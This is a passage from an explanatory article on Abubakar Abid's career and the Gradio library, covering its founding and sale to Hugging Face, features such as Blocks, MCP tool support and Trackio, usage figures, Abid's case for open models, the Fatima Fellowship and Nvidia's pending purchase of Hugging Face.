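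One of Zou's specialities was data valuation, which means working out how much each training example contributes to a model. Ghorbani and Zou had just published a method for it, *Data Shapley* (2019). The obvious method, removing an example and measuring how much worse the model gets, fails when examples overlap. Suppose a training set contains two copies of a photograph, and accuracy is 80% with one or both but 50% with neither. Removing either copy alone doesn't change accuracy, so both appear worthless. *Data Shapley* instead averages what an example adds to the different subsets of the data that it could join. With just these two copies, the first one added contributes 30 points and the second contributes nothing, so each is worth 15 on average. A company could use these values to spend its labelling budget on the kinds of data that help most.

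The two accounts are partly compatible. Users flag examples the model gets wrong, which makes these examples good candidates for labelling and retraining, and gathering more data in this way is already mentioned in the 2019 paper. But data valuation is not among the features or plans described there. It was probably the commercial ambition, while the sharing tool already existed. Afrakhteh also writes that the founders wanted to make it simple to build and share computer vision models, but the wording is so close to that of Abid's 2021 announcement that it hardly counts as a separate recollection.

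During the program, Gradio ran four pilots with companies that worked with speech or text, on material ranging from legal contracts to financial records. Afrakhteh says that these led to bigger clients, including the banks Wells Fargo and TD Bank. Abid presented the company at Pear's demo day in late September in Woodside, California. StrictlyVC (2019) reported that hundreds of investors came to see a dozen teams, each with less than $200,000 from Pear and no other institutional funding. Gradio raised a seed round afterwards, but Afrakhteh does not give the amount.

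The company then tried products for large businesses in several industries. Afrakhteh says it later turned to open source to win users faster. But the 2019 paper already calls Gradio an open-source package, so most likely the code was public from early on and the free library later became the company's main effort. By July 2021, the notes to The Gradient's podcast *Abubakar Abid on AI for Genomics, Gradio, and the Fatima Fellowship* (2021) described the company's product as an easy interface for any model and did not mention labelling or valuing data.

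### The sale

Gradio was working with Hugging Face before the sale. Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting demos, already ran Gradio demos, so their links kept working when a researcher's computer was turned off.

In late 2021 the team was five engineers in different parts of the world, presumably the four founders and Ahsen Khaliq, who had joined that year. In a January 2024 post, Abid wrote that a single investor, whom he did not name there, blocked the sale for weeks. The more the team pressed him, the more firmly he refused to sign, until he unexpectedly gave way. The five then signed the papers to shut down the company, and celebrated.

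Abid announced the sale on December 21, 2021. A language model wrote the first paragraph of the announcement, using a Gradio demo that generates the opening of an acquisition notice for any two companies. By then people had built more than 300,000 demos with Gradio.

Neither company appears to have published a price for the sale. The announcement and the newsletter that Gradio sent its users don't give one, and the company database Startup Map Cologne lists no amount for the sale or for any earlier funding. Hugging Face was more open about a later purchase. Metz (2024) reported in *Hugging Face CEO says he hears from 10 AI founders a week* that it had agreed to pay $10 million for the small company Argilla.

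## Leading Gradio at Hugging Face

Abid kept running the Gradio team after the sale. In *Building Machine Learning Apps in Python with Gradio*, Abid (2023) used the title of machine learning team lead, and the programme for a talk a year later also lists Abid as team lead. Stackforce, a third-party career-profile site, lists a promotion to Head of Applications in September 2025. The profile is partly in the first person and looks like a copy of Abid's own, but Hugging Face does not seem to have announced the new title.

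Some of the founders stayed too, including Ali Abid, who was still fixing Gradio's code in 2024. Later colleagues include Freddy Boulton, who presented Gradio on the podcast Talk Python, and Yuvraj Sharma, who announced one of its newest features in a post written with Abubakar Abid.

### From one function to whole applications

In an April 2025 post on Hugging Face, Abid recalled that the original library made one page from one function, but developers soon wanted chatbots, apps with several steps, and apps that show their output bit by bit. The team responded with Blocks, which gave developers smaller parts to combine rather than a ready-made template for each kind of app.

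With Blocks, a developer places boxes, buttons and images on a page and chooses which function runs when a visitor clicks or types. Balamuta (2026), in *Gradio Cheatsheet*, contrasts this with Streamlit, a rival library that reruns the whole script at every interaction. If a page includes a model that takes ten seconds to run, a visitor who moves an unrelated slider in Streamlit has to wait for the model again unless the developer has stored its result, which isn't necessary in Gradio.

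Developers can also write new components and publish them for others. In early 2024, Abid named a pop-up window, which works in any Gradio app, as the most generally useful so far. The team built another component, which displays information about functions, for its own documentation.

Chatbots show a reply a word or so at a time, and a developer known as oobabooga noticed that fast replies appeared late after an upgrade to Gradio 4. The data was reaching the browser on time, but Gradio 4 had switched to sending it as server-sent events, which most browsers handle before they redraw the screen. A fast chatbot sent so many events that the redrawing had to wait. Ali Abid and a colleague known as pngwn fixed the delay by limiting Gradio to 20 updates a second.

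The next version also sent less data, because it sent only the new part of a reply instead of resending the whole reply each time it grew. For a reply of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), this reduces the total sent from 125,250 tokens (1 + 2 + … + 500) to 500.

Version 5 followed in October 2024. According to Campus Technology's *Hugging Face Gradio 5 Offers AI-Powered App Creation and Enhanced Security*, it added an experimental "AI Playground", where a user describes an app in ordinary language and gets a working preview in the browser. Hugging Face also hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit the code, which matters more for a company's public website than for a page that a researcher opens for one cardiologist for an afternoon. Abid called apps built with version 5 "production-ready", a much stronger claim than was made for Gradio in 2019.

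### Apps that language models can use

Gradio's pages were designed for people, but programs can also call the functions behind them. In 2024 the team added a recorder that logs a person's steps in an app and generates code to repeat them. Abid said the goal was to make Gradio the easiest way to build interfaces for other programs as well as people.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in late 2024, extends this to language models. It is a standard way for the software around a language model to find out what outside programs are available and to run them. The programs are called tools. Gradio can turn an app into a set of tools with one extra setting, as in this version of the restaurant review function from the previous section:

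```python
import gradio as gr

def mood(review: str) -> str:
    """Label a restaurant review positive or negative."""
    return "positive" if "good" in review else "negative"

page = gr.Interface(fn=mood, inputs="text", outputs="text")
page.launch(mcp_server=True)
```

Hugging Face's *MCP Course documentation* lists what the setting does. Applied to `mood`, it works roughly like this:

1. Gradio registers `mood` as a tool. The input box tells it that the tool needs one piece of text, and the output box that the answer is also text. The line in triple quotation marks serves as the tool's description.
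2. Someone connects a chatbot to the app. The chatbot's software fetches the list of tools and adds their descriptions to the text that the language model receives.
3. The person asks whether a review is favourable. The language model produces a request to run `mood` on that review.
4. The software sends the request to the Gradio app, `mood` runs, and the answer comes back.
5. The language model uses the answer in its reply.

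The ordinary web page still opens. If the developer puts the app on Spaces, it gets an MCP badge and anyone can add it as a tool with one click, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. By default the tool accepts images only as web addresses, so Gradio supplies a second small server that uploads a file and returns its address.

This changes who is likely to notice a mistake. For the review "not good at all", `mood` still returns "positive". A visitor to the page would see the error at once and could flag it. A language model has also read the review and may well spot the contradiction, but it can't tell from the tool's description that `mood` only looks for the word "good". With a tool that reads heart scans, the model might have nothing to check the answer against. Abid's original case for Gradio, that people find a model's failures by trying it out, does not apply to apps that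 only other programs use.

### Joining models together

Daggr, an open-source library from early 2026, connects Gradio apps, hosted models and ordinary Python functions for tasks that need several models in a row. A shop might use it to cut the background out of a product photo, write a caption and translate the caption. The developer writes the connections in code because, according to InfoQ (2026), builders that work only by drag and drop often make it harder to track changes. Daggr then draws the connections as a diagram, where a user can inspect the result of each step and rerun just the one that failed. It also marks later steps as out of date, according to *daggr*, the library's package page.

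In August 2026 Sharma and Abid announced gr.Workflow, which brings such diagrams into Gradio itself. According to Plushcap's summary, *Build Anything with gr.Workflow*, the user can drag and drop the steps, and the finished diagram is also an app that people can open on Spaces and other programs can call. A step can be a Python function, a model, a search of a dataset or someone else's Gradio app. The connections are typed, so presumably a user can't feed a picture into a step that takes text.

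Building an app from other people's apps saves a lot of work, but each added step makes an error more likely. If each of three steps is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 73% of the time. It is therefore important to be able to inspect each step separately.

### Trackio

The team's other main product is Trackio, a tool for people who train models, which Hugging Face released in July 2025. Training can take days, and researchers log figures such as the error rate during it so that they can compare one attempt with another. Trackio stores these logs on the user's own computer and charts them in a Gradio page. Its commands match those of the established tool Weights & Biases, so users can switch by changing one line of code, according to Hugging Face's *Trackio documentation*.

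Users can also put the charts on Spaces and share a link. Storage there is temporary, so Trackio backs the data up to a Hugging Face dataset every five minutes, according to *Introducing Trackio* (2025). Trackio can record energy use too. In *trackio 0.45.1*, released in November, Abid, Nation and Noorassa (2026) describe Trackio as a library "for humans and AI agents". One advantage they give for agents is that logging data doesn't require an account.

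### How many people use Gradio

Hugging Face and Abid have published several usage figures, and they do not form a series.

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | More than 500,000 a month | "Users" who build demos | Abid |
| October 2024 | More than 2 million a month | "Users", with no mention of building | Campus Technology |
| April 2025 | More than 1 million a month | Developers who build and share apps | Hugging Face |

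Gradio's reported user count fell by half in six months, more likely because the 2 million figure includes people who only visited apps than because Gradio lost users. The first and last figures both seem to be counts of builders, so the number of builders may have doubled in 16 months, but nobody has explained how either figure was counted.

The number of apps is just as hard to track. People had built more than 300,000 demos by the time of the sale in 2021, and Campus Technology reported over 470,000 applications as of October 2024. Growth that slow would be odd during an AI boom, so perhaps the first figure includes temporary pages on researchers' own computers and the second covers only apps on Spaces. The closest figure for 2026 is from NVIDIA, which put the number of applications on Hugging Face at 1 million in September, but not all of those use Gradio.

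Abid's April 2025 post used the million developers as an occasion to give advice to people who write open-source libraries. There are five lessons:

- Build good basic parts rather than ready-made templates. Blocks is the example.
- "Embed virality directly into your library." Gradio's share links presumably did this, since everyone who received one also saw what Gradio could do.
- Focus on a niche, preferably one that is growing.
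- Have no roadmap except to release and improve quickly.
- Give users as many ways as possible to use what the library produces. The recorder and the MCP setting both fit this.

The advice is plausible, but it comes from one library that succeeded, and others may have done the same things and failed. The third lesson may explain more of Gradio's success than the others. Several of the popular projects that Abid lists, such as Automatic1111 and Fooocus, generate images, a field that grew rapidly in 2022 and would have brought users to any library that served it well. Abid does not mention Hugging Face's ownership in any of the five headings, though it gave Gradio free hosting and exposure to the people most likely to need it.

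### The case for open models

In a 2024 post on Hugging Face, Abid also argued that software engineers should build their products on open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, rather than on closed ones that only their developer can supply. Abid thought researchers already had good reasons to prefer open models, because they can examine them and repeat experiments on them. The post gave three reasons meant for engineers who just want to send text to a model over the internet and get an answer back.

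The first was reliability. At least seven companies were already offering Meta's Llama 3 70B, so a product could switch suppliers if one failed. If two suppliers are each down 1% of the time, independently, both are down only 0.01% of the time. The second was that a company using an open model can move to its own servers without rewriting its prompts. Running a successful product that way may eventually be cheaper and faster. The third was flexibility. Suppliers differ in speed, price and features, so a company could use a cheap one for free users and a fast one for paying customers.

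The best counter-argument is that having seven suppliers of an open model doesn't help if that model gets a task wrong and a closed model gets it right. Nusca (2026) reported in *It's official* that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the rival it chose for comparison was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which is also closed. SiliconANGLE also judges that the tools around open models are mostly not yet good enough for large companies.

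But PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai have achieved strong results in areas such as programming at lower cost. That makes Abid's argument stronger than it was in 2024 for the many products that don't need the best model.

Abid's three reasons do not all hold up equally well today. OpenAI now sells Astra through Amazon's cloud as well as its own service, so a closed model can have more than one supplier. But OpenAI can still withdraw it, whereas a company that has downloaded an open model can keep it. The second reason depends on scale. People who download open models need computers to run them on, usually with Nvidia's chips (Fortune, 2026), and a small company may never have enough users to justify the cost. Switching suppliers is also less seamless than Abid suggested, because some compress a model to save memory, which can change its answers.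 Abid works for a company that hosts open models, so he has an interest in the question, but that does not determine whether his argument is right.

### The Fatima Fellowship

Alongside his work on Gradio, Abid founded the Fatima Fellowship in 2021 for students who want to do a PhD in computer science but have had little chance to do research. It is named after Fatima al-Fihri, who founded the world's oldest running university, in Fez, in 859, according to the fellowship's *The Fatima Al-Fihri Predoctoral Fellowship*. Students from any country can apply, and the fellowship expects most to be in the later years of a first degree or on a master's course. Each fellow spends nine months on a research project with a mentor, either a PhD student or an established researcher. The aim is to strengthen fellows' PhD applications, mainly to universities in the United States.

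The Fatima Fellowship is free, but its organisers ask for 10 to 20 hours a week, which must be hard for students who also have to earn a living. Hugging Face sponsored the 2022 round (Banerjee, 2022, *Fatima Predoctoral Fellowship 2022*). Students from 52 countries applied in one year, according to MIT Media Lab's *Praneeth Vepakomma named Fatima Fellowship mentor*. In *Invitation To Join the Fatima Fellowship Program 2024*, Baltaji (2024) announced another round in July 2024.

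The fellowship does not appear to have published how many fellows went on to a PhD. Even a high share would be hard to interpret, because the program chooses students who are already promising. A comparison of fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be better evidence of the program's effect.

### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On September 3, 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. The sum is surely a joke, because 129,303 is the number of the hugging face emoji in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. PYMNTS reports that about $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's investors and up to $1 billion, in shares, to employees who stay on.

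Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before to stay independent, according to Nusca. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, now wants to reach 100 million "AI builders", up from 18 million users. Nvidia probably wants to sell more chips, and open models give many smaller customers a reason to buy them. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, estimates that seven companies provide about 70% of Nvidia's revenue, and several of them are designing their own chips.

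As of early December 2026, Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is still pending, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. In late October, the US Justice Department was examining whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key route by which AI models reach users, and whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

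Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and that developers won't have to use Nvidia's hardware. Huang did not mention Gradio in his announcement, and Abid does not seem to have commented publicly on the deal. Gradio is open source, so anyone could keep developing a copy if Nvidia lost interest. The free hosting that many Gradio apps use on Spaces is more at risk, because whoever owns Hugging Face decides how long it lasts.
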